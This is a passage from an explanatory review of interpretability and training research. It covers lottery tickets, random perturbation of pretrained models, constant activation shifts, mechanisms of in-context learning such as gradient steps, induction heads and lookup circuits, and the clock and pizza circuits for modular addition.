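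These "winning tickets" still needed training. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues left every weight at its random value and learned only which connections to keep. The part they extracted from a large untrained network classified photographs about as well as a smaller, normally trained network.

Choosing which connections to keep can replace adjusting their weights because a large network has so many possible combinations. If three parallel connections have weights of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.3, keeping different subsets gives eight possible totals, from −0.4 to 1.2. A network that needs a total weight of 0.5 can keep the first two. Only the parts of the solution exist beforehand, though. The information about the task is in the choice of connections, which Ramanujan and colleagues made using gradient descent.

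Later work also narrowed the original result. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle and other colleagues found that the method failed on larger image networks when they reset the weights to their starting values, but worked when they reset them to values from slightly later in training. In those networks, early training had apparently added something that the starting weights lacked.

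### Wolfram's minimal models

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, takes the idea of found solutions further in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning? Some Minimal Models* (2024). His simplest models are grids of black and white cells, with no adjustable numbers. Each cell's colour depends on the cells just above it, according to one of two fixed rules, and training selects the rule for each cell. A program changes the rule for one cell at random, runs the grid, and keeps the change unless the result is further from the target.

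This is selection in the strict sense, and it works for several simple tasks. The trained grids produce the right output, but Wolfram can find no plan in their patterns, and repeated runs arrive at different arrangements. He concludes that training fits together pieces of computation that happen to be useful, as someone might build a wall from irregular stones, rather than building a mechanism in an orderly way.

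Even so, training is very different from guess and check. Suppose a task requires the right choice between two rules at each of 100 places, and each correct choice improves the result. Guessing all 100 at once would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Changing one place at a time and keeping the improvements takes about 450. The pieces may be there by chance, but training arranges them in many small steps, each of which preserves earlier progress. In that sense training builds its solution, although it follows no plan.

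The models show that training can succeed without producing an orderly mechanism, but not that large networks lack one. A grid that only has to hit a target need not develop parts that a person would recognise, whereas a network that has to handle many related cases may do better with a reusable procedure.

### Random variants of pretrained language models

The question arises again for language models because engineers train them in stages, first pretraining them on a huge body of text and then post-training them to improve at particular tasks. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) replaces the second stage with random guessing. The method makes up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, scores them on a small set of problems and keeps the best 50. These 50 vote on the answer to each new problem. Unlike evolution strategies, the method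 has only one round, so it cannot build on earlier improvements.

With the same training computation, the random method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. The comparison with PPO and GRPO was uneven, because those models gave one answer while the random method used a vote. In a test on Countdown, the number puzzle, Gan and Isola also took a vote over 50 answers from each of the other methods, and all three rose to about 79%. Keeping only the best random copy worked much worse than keeping 50.

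Voting can make a model much more accurate. If a model reaches the correct answer in 40% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%, most of its attempts are wrong, but the most common answer among 50 independent attempts will nearly always be correct.

Gan and Isola focus more on how common the good copies are. In one family of models, the share of random copies that beat the original by a given margin rose steadily with model size. Copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others, so they describe the surroundings of a large pretrained model as a thicket of specialists. Untrained networks had no such surroundings, and the method barely improved them at any size. It also failed to improve a pretrained model with only 100 million weights.

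A small network that predicts the next value of a curve showed the same pattern. Without pretraining, random changes to its weights barely affected its output. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, randomly changed copies of the network continued a given curve in many ways, and some copies followed a straight line closely. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted the line almost perfectly, so random changes could improve it very little. The variety of the pretraining data seems to matter, as well as the amount.

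Some of the gains were superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, the vote among random copies of a model with 3 billion weights reached 86.7%. Of that, 19 percentage points came from putting answers the model already got right into the format the marking program required. Another 12.3 points came from problems the original model had got wrong.

### The same gains without changing the weights

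Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced these gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* and then tested how much of the model has to change. On Countdown, a model with 7 billion weights scored 66.6% by itself and 90.8% with the full method. Adding noise to one layer recovered much of that gain. They then left all the weights unchanged and made each "copy" by adding a random number to the model's score for each possible token. Each copy kept its random numbers the same for every problem and every step of the answer.

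A fixed set of numbers like this can only change the choice of token when the scores are close. If one token scores 2.0 and another 1.8, adding 0.3 to the second changes the choice, but the same addition has no effect when the first token leads by 3. The original network still processes the problem and computes the scores. Yet on a set of competition mathematics problems, selection and voting among these copies raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of copies with changed weights. With 5,000 copies of each kind and the original test conditions, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better in three of the other six.

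Ordinary sampling explains much of the gain in strong models. When the 7-billion-weight model answered each competition problem 50 times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, the majority answer was right 77.7% of the time. Selection mattered more in weaker models, where many of the votes were unreliable. On one chemistry task, though, selection partly favoured a tendency to give the most common answer.

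Dufour and colleagues therefore attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting, and see no need to explain them by specialists in the space of weights. This weakens the argument that high scores are evidence of a thicket, but, as they accept, it doesn't show that there is no thicket. They tested no language model with more than 7 billion weights. They also found that a linear approximation reproduced 89.7% of the token changes caused by noise in the weights, and infer that such noise acts mainly by shifting the tokens' scores. But even in that approximation, the shifts vary with the input, so a fixed set of random numbers can't reproduce them.

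The frozen model is even stronger evidence that post-training finds solutions already nearby rather than building them. If a model solves many more problems once someone adds random numbers to its output and takes a vote, it could already do most of the necessary reasoning. Neither paper suggests that pretraining works this way, and random guessing fails on untrained networks, which is evidence that it doesn't.

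### When good variants are common

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer an explanation of why random changes sometimes work. They first studied LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by adding a restricted change to its weight matrices. They measured how fine-tuning altered the model's activations on each input, then separated the average alteration from the part that varied between inputs. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, the average alone kept 85% of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the varying part alone kept 61%.

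They then trained only a constant shift, one list of numbers per layer that the model adds to its activations. Average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift needed about 40,000 trained numbers and LoRA needed 9.2 million. Since the shift is the same for every input, any difference in how the model handles two questions has to come from the original network.

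On this account, a random change to the weights produces a specialist when it pushes the activations into the range that brings out the relevant behaviour. Good variants should therefore be common when that range is wide. Gröger and colleagues measured the range for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or copying the input, by stretching and rotating a trained shift until it stopped working. They also tried 300 random changes to the weights of each model. No random change produced a lasting improvement in the quarter of cases with the narrowest ranges, while one did in 17% of the quarter with the widest. The trend supports their explanation, but most cases with the widest ranges still showed no lasting improvement.

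A constant shift can also add new behaviour. Two of the nine behaviours were an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary table of words, which no model could have learned in pretraining, and models learned these as well with the shift as with LoRA. The shift's success therefore can't by itself show that a model already had an ability. Gröger and colleagues also require the shift to work on inputs outside its training data, a test that a memorised table would fail.

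Their clearest evidence comes from versions of OLMo-2 saved during training. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a constant shift raised the model's accuracy at classifying texts from 57% to 86%. On science questions, neither the shift nor LoRA beat always giving the most frequent answer until about 105 billion tokens, so before then the model apparently had no ability for them to bring out. When the task was to write in a given script, such as Thai, LoRA could get the model to use at least 40 of 42 scripts at 9 billion tokens, while a constant shift managed only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the shift managed 38 to 41. Fine-tuning seems to have built an ability that the model lacked early on, and later it could get the same result by bringing out an ability the model already had from pretraining.

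## Learning from a prompt with the weights fixed

A few examples in a prompt can change a language model's behaviour much as fine-tuning does, but without changing its weights. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses prompts that list short sentences, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label. For example, pleasant sentences get "foo" and complaints get "bar". If the prompt ends with a new complaint and an arrow, the model continues with "bar". Nothing in its training data gave the labels these meanings, so they must come from the prompt.

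Researchers call this in-context learning. Some take the term literally and claim that training has produced a second learning algorithm, which the network runs in its activations. Others think the network recognises a task it already knows, or copies from the prompt by a simple rule.

### A second learning algorithm or a response to evidence

Researchers had already made this claim about recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry their activations from each step to the next. Matthew Botvinick's group at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train such a network on bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between slot machines without knowing how often each one pays out. The machines changed from one episode to the next, and the network's input included its last action and reward. With its weights frozen after training, the network still tried the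 machines at the start of an episode and then settled on the better one. The group concluded that reinforcement learning had produced a second, separate learning algorithm, which ran in the network's activations.

Some people interested in AI safety took this as evidence that learning algorithms, and perhaps inner optimisers, arise spontaneously in training. One critic replied online that basic theory predicts the result, because the rewards so far are the only evidence about which machine is better and any good policy has to depend on them. Training had produced such a policy, the critic argued, so the network was just conditioning on its observations. The critic accepted that one could also call this a learning algorithm, but objected to treating it as a discovery. Others pointed out that experienced researchers had considered it a discovery.

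A simpler case shows how the two descriptions are related. Suppose we train a network to predict coin tosses, using a new coin for every sequence, with all probabilities of heads equally likely. The prediction with the lowest average loss is the probability of heads given the tosses so far. After h heads in n tosses, this is

p = (h + 1)/(n + 2).

After seven heads in ten tosses, p is 8/12, or about 0.67. The Bayesian reading of in-context learning is that the network conditions on its observations, with the range of coins in training acting as its prior. Xie and colleagues proposed a version of this for language models. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes their version as inference about the hidden concepts behind the pretraining documents.

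Now let x be the next toss, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The formula's new prediction is exactly

p + (x − p)/(n + 3).

If the eleventh toss is heads, p rises from 8/12 to 9/13. Each toss corrects the estimate by a fraction of its error, which is a learning rule. It is also gradient descent on the squared error ½(x − p)², with a step size of 1/(n + 3). So "conditions on its observations" and "runs a learning algorithm" can both apply to the same network, because the first describes its task and the second describes one procedure for carrying it out.

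Other procedures would produce the same predictions. A recurrent network could count heads and tosses instead of updating an estimate. A transformer could store each toss separately and average them whenever it predicts. Interventions can distinguish these procedures. Changing what the transformer stored at the first toss would alter a prediction made much later, whereas a recurrent network has no separate record of that toss to change.

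In related experiments, recurrent networks made choices that looked like the result of planning, but a network could make the same choices without planning if it had a suitable response to each history of rewards.

### One gradient step in an attention layer

In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers learn from a prompt by gradient descent, and showed that an attention layer can carry out a step of it on the examples in the prompt.

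Suppose the prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, followed by a query q. We want to predict the answer to q with a linear rule, w·q. The loss on the examples is

L(w) = (1/2N)·Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and its slope is (1/N)·Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. If w starts at zero, the slope is −(1/N)·Σyᵢxᵢ, and one step of size η moves w to (η/N)·Σyᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the query is then

(η/N)·Σyᵢ(xᵢ·q).

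An attention layer can compute this sum directly. It can score each example's relevance as xᵢ·q, multiply each yᵢ by its score, and add the results, with the layer's weights supplying the constant η/N. This is linear attention, which uses the scores as they are. Ordinary attention first applies softmax, which converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.4, the first example contributes 2 × (1 × 3) = 6 and the second contributes 4 × (2 × 3) = 24. Multiplying the total by 0.4/2 gives a prediction of 6, which is correct if each answer is twice its input. Gradient descent would have reached w = 2, but the layer computes the prediction directly from the examples without computing w.

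One step is enough here only because the step size suits these inputs. The curvature of the loss is the average of the squared inputs, 2.5, and the step size is 1/2.5, or 0.4. If the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, the same layer predicts 24 instead of 6.

A network can take smaller steps over several layers. At a step size of 0.2, successive layers predict 3, 4.5 and 5.25. After each step, the network has to subtract its current prediction for each example from that example's answer, and the next layer uses the resulting errors. In the first step, the error equals the answer because the starting prediction is zero, so you can't tell from a single step whether a network corrects errors or only adds up answers weighted by similarity.

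### What small transformers learn

The construction shows that attention can do this, but not that training produces it. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small linear-attention models on regression problems and found that a one-layer model came to behave almost exactly like one well-chosen step of gradient descent.

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analysed linear attention on prompts where an input and its answer are separate tokens, as in ordinary text. In their analysis, the first layer joins each input to its answer. Each later layer takes a step of a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs to speed up convergence. The trained weights closely matched this pattern, although the analysis restricted which weights the models could use.

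Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended the construction to classification. In their task, each prompt contains points on a sphere and their class labels, and a point's class depends on which of several hidden centres is nearest. They trained one-layer models with linear attention and with softmax attention, and compared each with its corresponding gradient step. The comparisons included the probability of the correct class on 512 prompts and how predictions responded to small changes in the query. They report that both models learned the constructed solutions.

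For softmax attention, the corresponding procedure is kernel gradient descent, which measures similarity with a curved function instead of a simple product. Its step size also shrinks when many examples lie near the query. The resulting score for each class is proportional to the share of attention on examples of that class. If two examples of class A get shares of 0.5 and 0.3, and one of class B gets 0.2, the scores for A and B are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2. One could equally call this a vote in which the examples most like the query count most.

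Von Oswald described the follow-up work in a short talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*. The hypothesis is that predicting the next token involves an inner optimiser, with early layers pairing each element of a sequence with the next and later layers fitting an implicit rule to those pairs. The team tested this on sequences of vectors. They generated each sequence by choosing a random matrix and applying it repeatedly, adding a little noise each time. The best prediction comes from least squares, which requires inverting a matrix at every position.

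A linear attention layer can compute one term of a series that approaches this inverse. For ordinary numbers, the series is 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, so for a = 0.8 the first three terms give 1.24, close to the true 1.25. The researchers could analyse a single layer thoroughly, but relied on probes for deeper models. The probes recovered the correct prediction and the approximate inverse more accurately from later layers, but the network may not use this inverse. Von Oswald called the displayed example cherry-picked, and the team mostly did not study language models.

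Some readers of the original result called it strong evidence that inner optimisers exist. One online commenter objected that the layer contains no separate objective. On this view, its arithmetic matches a gradient step on squared error, but nobody could make it minimise another loss by changing a stored goal, as they could with a general optimisation program. Someone else asked whether a network would qualify as an optimiser if its prompt could switch it between three losses, and suggested that there may be no clear boundary. The layer also does not compare candidates, so it does not meet the definition that Hubinger and colleagues use, even if gradient descent describes its arithmetic exactly.

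### Extending the result to language models

The small models were trained only on regression or classification from a prompt, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. In 2023 Lingfeng Shen and colleagues argued that the results don't carry over to language models. One of their arguments was that the sum Σyᵢ(xᵢ·q) is the same whatever the order of the examples, but a language model's output often depends on it.

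Gao and Gao found support for this. They measure a model's preference for the correct label over the other label as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, in nats. A preference of 2 nats means that the correct label is about seven times as probable. On half of their prompts, reordering the examples changed the preference by more than one nat. This counts against a single gradient descent step on all the examples at once, but not against gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time, which would depend on their order.

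Hill and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on in-context regression fail when the prompts come from a different distribution than in training, whereas a general least-squares procedure would not. This is good evidence that these networks don't carry out least squares. They could still be taking a gradient step with a built-in step size, since that also failed in the example above when the inputs doubled. But this is a much narrower procedure than "gradient descent" suggests.

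### Copying and compact task descriptions

A well-known alternative is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in language models in 2022. It copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Quill" and later contains "Ada" again. An attention head in an early layer has already recorded at the position of "Quill" that the previous token was "Ada". When the model reaches the second "Ada", a head in a later layer uses that record to attend to "Quill" and raises its score as the next token.

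If "Ada" has occurred several times, followed by different words, the later head can average over them. After two cases of "Ada Quill" and one of "Ada Marsh", it would favour "Quill" by two to one. The network has then estimated a probability from the prompt using only matching and copying.

Exact copying can't explain how a model answers a query that hasn't appeared earlier in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", for example, a model can answer "light". In 2023 Hendel and colleagues took the activations at the last arrow in such prompts, which they called a task vector, and inserted them at the arrow in a prompt without examples, such as "big →". The model then often carried out the task on the new word. Todd and colleagues built similar "function vectors" from the outputs of a few attention heads.

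A task vector seems to be a compact description of the task, but it can't describe every task. Dong and colleagues propose that it acts as a single example, made by blending the examples in the prompt. Suppose the task is to swap "hot" and "cold", which the network represents as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two examples are hot → cold and cold → hot, and adding them gives an input of (1, 1) and an answer of (1, 1). After one gradient step on this blended example, the prediction is (1, 1) for either word. A step on the separate examples gives the right answer for both. Dong and colleagues report that task vectors inserted into language models failed on tasks with this kind of structure.

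Xiong and colleagues found that fixed vectors also work poorly on tasks that need several steps of reasoning about the query. They offer a more flexible description. For any attention head,

output with the examples = w × (output without them) + b,

where w is the share of the head's attention that does not go to the examples, and b is what the head copies from them. If 60% of the attention goes to the examples, w is 0.4. This equation holds for any attention head, so it doesn't favour one mechanism over another. The empirical finding is that w and b vary little between queries on the same task. Xiong and colleagues averaged them over queries and used the averages in place of the examples. On eight tasks and four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, this worked better overall than earlier methods and recovered much of the benefit of the examples. Much of what the examples do therefore seems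 not to depend on comparing them afresh with each query.

Researchers can test which mechanism matters more by removing each kind of head. According to Xiong and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the heads that produce function vectors contribute much more to learning from a few examples than induction heads do, and that the important heads vary with the task. This narrows the role of simple copying, but a function vector could represent a task learned from the prompt or one already learned in training.

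### Recognising a known task or estimating a new one

The Bayesian reading covers both possibilities. Suppose the training data for the coin-tossing network had come from only two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the best prediction for the next toss would be almost exactly 0.9, because the evidence strongly favours the first coin. A network that had seen coins of every kind would predict 61/102, or about 0.60. Both networks condition on their observations, but the first recognises one of its two training coins, while the second estimates the coin's probability of heads. Testing them on a coin unlike either of those two would reveal the difference.

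In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) ran a richer version of this experiment. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols and varied the number of Markov chains that generated the training sequences. Each sequence came from one chain, a table that gives the probability of each possible next symbol based on the current one. They traced four circuits by removing connections inside the trained networks, each circuit approximating a different way to predict the next symbol.

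| What the prediction uses | How the circuit works | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of single symbols in the prompt | The first attention layer averages over the prompt | Early in training, for almost any number of chains |
| Frequencies of pairs of symbols in the prompt | An induction head finds earlier cases of the current symbol and averages what followed | With more than about 94 chains |
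| A known chain, recognised from single symbols | The network combines the average with the current symbol to retrieve stored probabilities | With fewer than about 94 chains, for a time |
| A known chain, recognised from pairs | The network encodes each pair, averages the codes and uses the result to retrieve stored probabilities | Later, with up to about 7,000 chains |

In the last circuit, the averaged code is a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues replaced it with the vector from a sequence produced by another chain, the network predicted according to that chain. They also found that the vector mainly encodes how likely each known chain is, rather than the pair frequencies. This supports the claim that the network recognises a task.

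The threshold of 94 chains seems to depend on which circuit forms first. At that number, training runs that differed only in their random starting weights either formed an induction head quickly or never formed one. Slowing the induction head's formation roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain, raised the threshold tenfold. With somewhat more than 94 chains, a network first learned to estimate probabilities for new chains and later switched to recognising the chains it was trained on, which lowered its training loss but made it worse on new chains. The upper limit of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and a different measurement suggested about 5,000.

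Finding a task vector doesn't by itself show that a network only recognises known tasks. Gibson and colleagues built a simpler model that had no induction head and relied entirely on an averaged code. It predicted new chains well when it had trained on enough chains and the code had room for roughly all 100 probabilities in a table. When it had trained on only a few chains, it memorised them even if the code had that much room.

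One network can also use different mechanisms within a single prompt. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) cut several sequences of vectors into pieces and mixed the pieces together. A label before each piece identified its sequence, and the labels changed from prompt to prompt. To predict the first vector after a label, a model had to recall which sequence the label stood for. For later vectors, it could also infer the sequence from the vectors themselves. Their transformer learned to predict the second vector after a label much earlier in training than the first, and they found separate circuits for the two predictions. Similarly, they found that when the language model OLMo learned to translate from examples, it could continue a translation before it could reliably start one.

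### A lookup circuit in language models

Gao and Gao traced how three language models with 3 to 4 billion weights learn arbitrary labels from a prompt. They describe the process as a lookup:

1. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", into the activations at the label that follows it.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
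3. About ninety heads in later layers compare this class with the stored ones and copy the labels from the positions that match.
4. The remaining layers turn the copied information into scores for the next token. About two dozen heads also push against the most recent label, which offsets a tendency to repeat it.

In an attention head, one part of the stored information (the key) determines which positions the head reads from, and another (the value) determines what it copies, so Gao and Gao could test the two separately. In Qwen3-4B, one of the three models, exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt shifted the preference by 7.18 nats. Patching in only the values at the label positions, in nine of the later layers, reproduced 86% of this effect. They then kept the labels unchanged and replaced one sentence with one from the other class, which shifted the preference by 2.87 nats. Patching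 in only the keys in the same layers reproduced 2.35 nats of that shift. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class had almost no effect.

No single head was essential. Removing twenty of the heads that look up labels lowered the preference for the correct label by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by only 0.02. In another test, Gao and Gao kept 189 of the model's 1,152 heads and the late feedforward layers (which process each position separately), and replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from comparable prompts. They did this only at the end of the prompt, so the test relies on the model having stored the classes and labels normally. The preference rose by 0.89 nats on one set of labels. The 189 heads are therefore enough to retrieve the label, but they don't exactly reproduce the model, because the replaced heads normally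 lower the preference for the correct label.

The lookup also depends on repetition. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. When no label has appeared twice, the lookup heads mostly attend to the first token in the prompt and retrieve nothing useful. Gao and Gao found a direction in the activations that signals repetition and shifts this attention towards the labels. When they trained small transformers from scratch, this control appeared only if labels that had occurred once were unreliable in the training data.

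The other two models stored and retrieved labels in much the same way, but some details differed. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels weakened the lookup in Qwen but did not clearly weaken it in the others. A formula for the lookup heads' attention that was fitted to prompts with twelve examples failed on prompts with eighteen. The study covers short sentences, mostly with two classes, so it does not show how models learn longer or more complicated tasks from a prompt.

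The lookup adds up labels according to how well their examples match the query, which is also what one step of kernel gradient descent from zero does, although Gao and Gao say that their circuit contains nothing like a gradient update. A clearer difference would appear in later steps, where gradient descent subtracts what the model already predicts for each example. Gao and Gao found no such correction. The heads that oppose a label do so because it is recent, not because the model has already accounted for it. "Lookup" therefore describes the known mechanism more closely. The lookup heads resemble induction heads that match classes instead of tokens, and the code for the query's class resembles a function vector, so these explanations are partly compatible.

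When the labels are real words, what the model learns from the prompt competes with what it already knows. Gao and Gao labelled sentences about animals "animal" and sentences about food "food", then swapped the labels, and did the same with other pairs. In Qwen3-4B, the examples contributed about 2.87 nats to the model's preference between labels, and the words' ordinary meanings contributed about 2.52. When the labels were swapped, the two contributions nearly cancelled, leaving a preference of 0.35 nats for the labels used in the prompt. This preference was −0.03 nats in a model with 0.6 billion weights and 1.05 in one with 8 billion, so the larger model followed the examples more.

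The models could not learn some distinctions however many examples the prompt contained, such as those that depended on the third letter of a word or on its parity. When Gao and Gao wrote the correct class into the activations at each label, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The lookup could therefore use the class once it was there, but the model had not derived it from the examples. In these tasks, a model learns from its prompt which label goes with a class it can already represent, but does not learn to form a new class.

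## How trained networks do arithmetic

"The network learned to add" can mean that its answers are right, or that it carries out a particular procedure for adding. Arithmetic is good for separating these claims because several procedures for addition are well known, and we can work out how interfering with each would change its behaviour. The clearest results come from small networks that only do arithmetic.

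### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, we add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. We could find this answer in a table of all 144 pairs or by adding angles. Each hour is 30° of the dial, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. These add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3.

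Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition with a modulus of 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too. They report that it works in four steps:

1. The first weights turn each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency. Raising a by 1 moves the point k/113 of a full turn.
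2. The attention heads and the next layer combine the two inputs, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the final weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.
4. The network adds up these scores for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 is 112/113 of a turn away from the correct one, which is almost a full circle, so it scores 0.998 against the correct answer's 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

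Nanda and colleagues found the waves with a Fourier transform, a standard calculation that rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves. It works on any table, so the important finding is how few waves the network needed. Waves at the five frequencies accounted for nearly all of the weights that turn neuron activations into scores. The transform was not trained to find a match, so it avoids the problem with the flexible translations, which made even random Pythia models appear to follow a procedure.

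Interventions also supported the account. When the researchers replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. The neurons pass on their results along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers removed those directions, the loss was 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

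### When the network learned to add

The network fitted its training pairs early but failed on most others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on those other pairs rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Nanda and colleagues measured how much earlier versions of the network relied on the five frequencies.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using these frequencies. Over the next 8,000, its results on new pairs barely changed, but removing the five frequencies increasingly worsened its results on the training pairs. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the procedure. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the last phase, when the last of the memorised solution disappeared.

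Under a functional definition of learning, the network learned to add new pairs at around 10,000 passes. Under a structural definition, it started learning to do so thousands of passes earlier, when tests of its answers would have revealed little.

The networks also needed weight decay, or something similar, to grok. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which favours the wave procedure because it needs smaller weights than memorisation does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They used this explanation to predict two further effects, which they then observed.

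### The pizza procedure

Similar networks do not always add angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a modulus of 59 and found that some used the procedure above, which they call the clock, while others used a different one, which they call the pizza.

The pizza procedure also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of half past seven. So does the midpoint between 6 and 9, though it is closer to the centre. The midpoint between 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards half past one. All these pairs add up to 3 on the dial, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the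 lines look like slices of pizza.

The two procedures give an answer c different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 7 and 8 but only 0.26 for 5 and 10, although both pairs add up to 3 modulo 12. It is zero for two numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 4 and 10. The procedure therefore gives the same result for both of these pairs, even though the first adds up to 8 and the second to 2.

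With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some are close enough to cause errors. The network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely compensated by using several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six. When they isolated one of the main circles, the network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

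The architecture seems to influence which procedure a network learns. The clock multiplies values from the two inputs. Attention can do this because it multiplies information by relevance scores that also depend on the input. The pizza needs only absolute values, which two ordinary neurons can compute as |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed, equal weights to normal attention, the networks switched quite abruptly from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched later.

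Many networks used neither procedure cleanly. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% met their strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Among those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

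### One template for both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single strategy. This strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which we can identify a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

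Each frequency in a network narrows down the answer only approximately. In the network with modulus 113, frequency 14 gives the correct answer the highest score and gives slightly lower scores to answers that differ from it by 8 or 16. Another frequency gives high scores to answers at a different spacing, and only the correct answer scores highly at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues call these sets of high-scoring numbers approximate cosets. They prove that a neuron in the first layer whose inputs follow a single wave responds only to such a set.

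Researchers tested the theory on two kinds of transformer and on plain layered networks, with one to four layers and many different moduli. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus should roughly double the number of frequencies. The measurements fitted this well. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact remainders. Many of the plain networks stayed fully accurate when their neurons were replaced with simple waves. Later layers of the transformers also needed waves in the sum a + b, so the simplest version of the theory does not describe every neuron.

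The template does not fix how a network combines its two inputs, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place the shared solution at Marr's computational level. I think it is closer to a rough description of a procedure, since it specifies how to find the sum as well as what the sum is. Either way, two networks can follow the same broad strategy using different steps. We can predict how many frequencies a network will use from the template alone, but to predict that near-opposite inputs will get low scores, we also have to know that the network uses the pizza.

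### Sums in language models

Language models are trained on sums mixed in with other data, and the addition they do is normally not modular. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, Pythia with 6.9 billion, and GPT-J. The prompts were calculations such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and answers that fit in one token.

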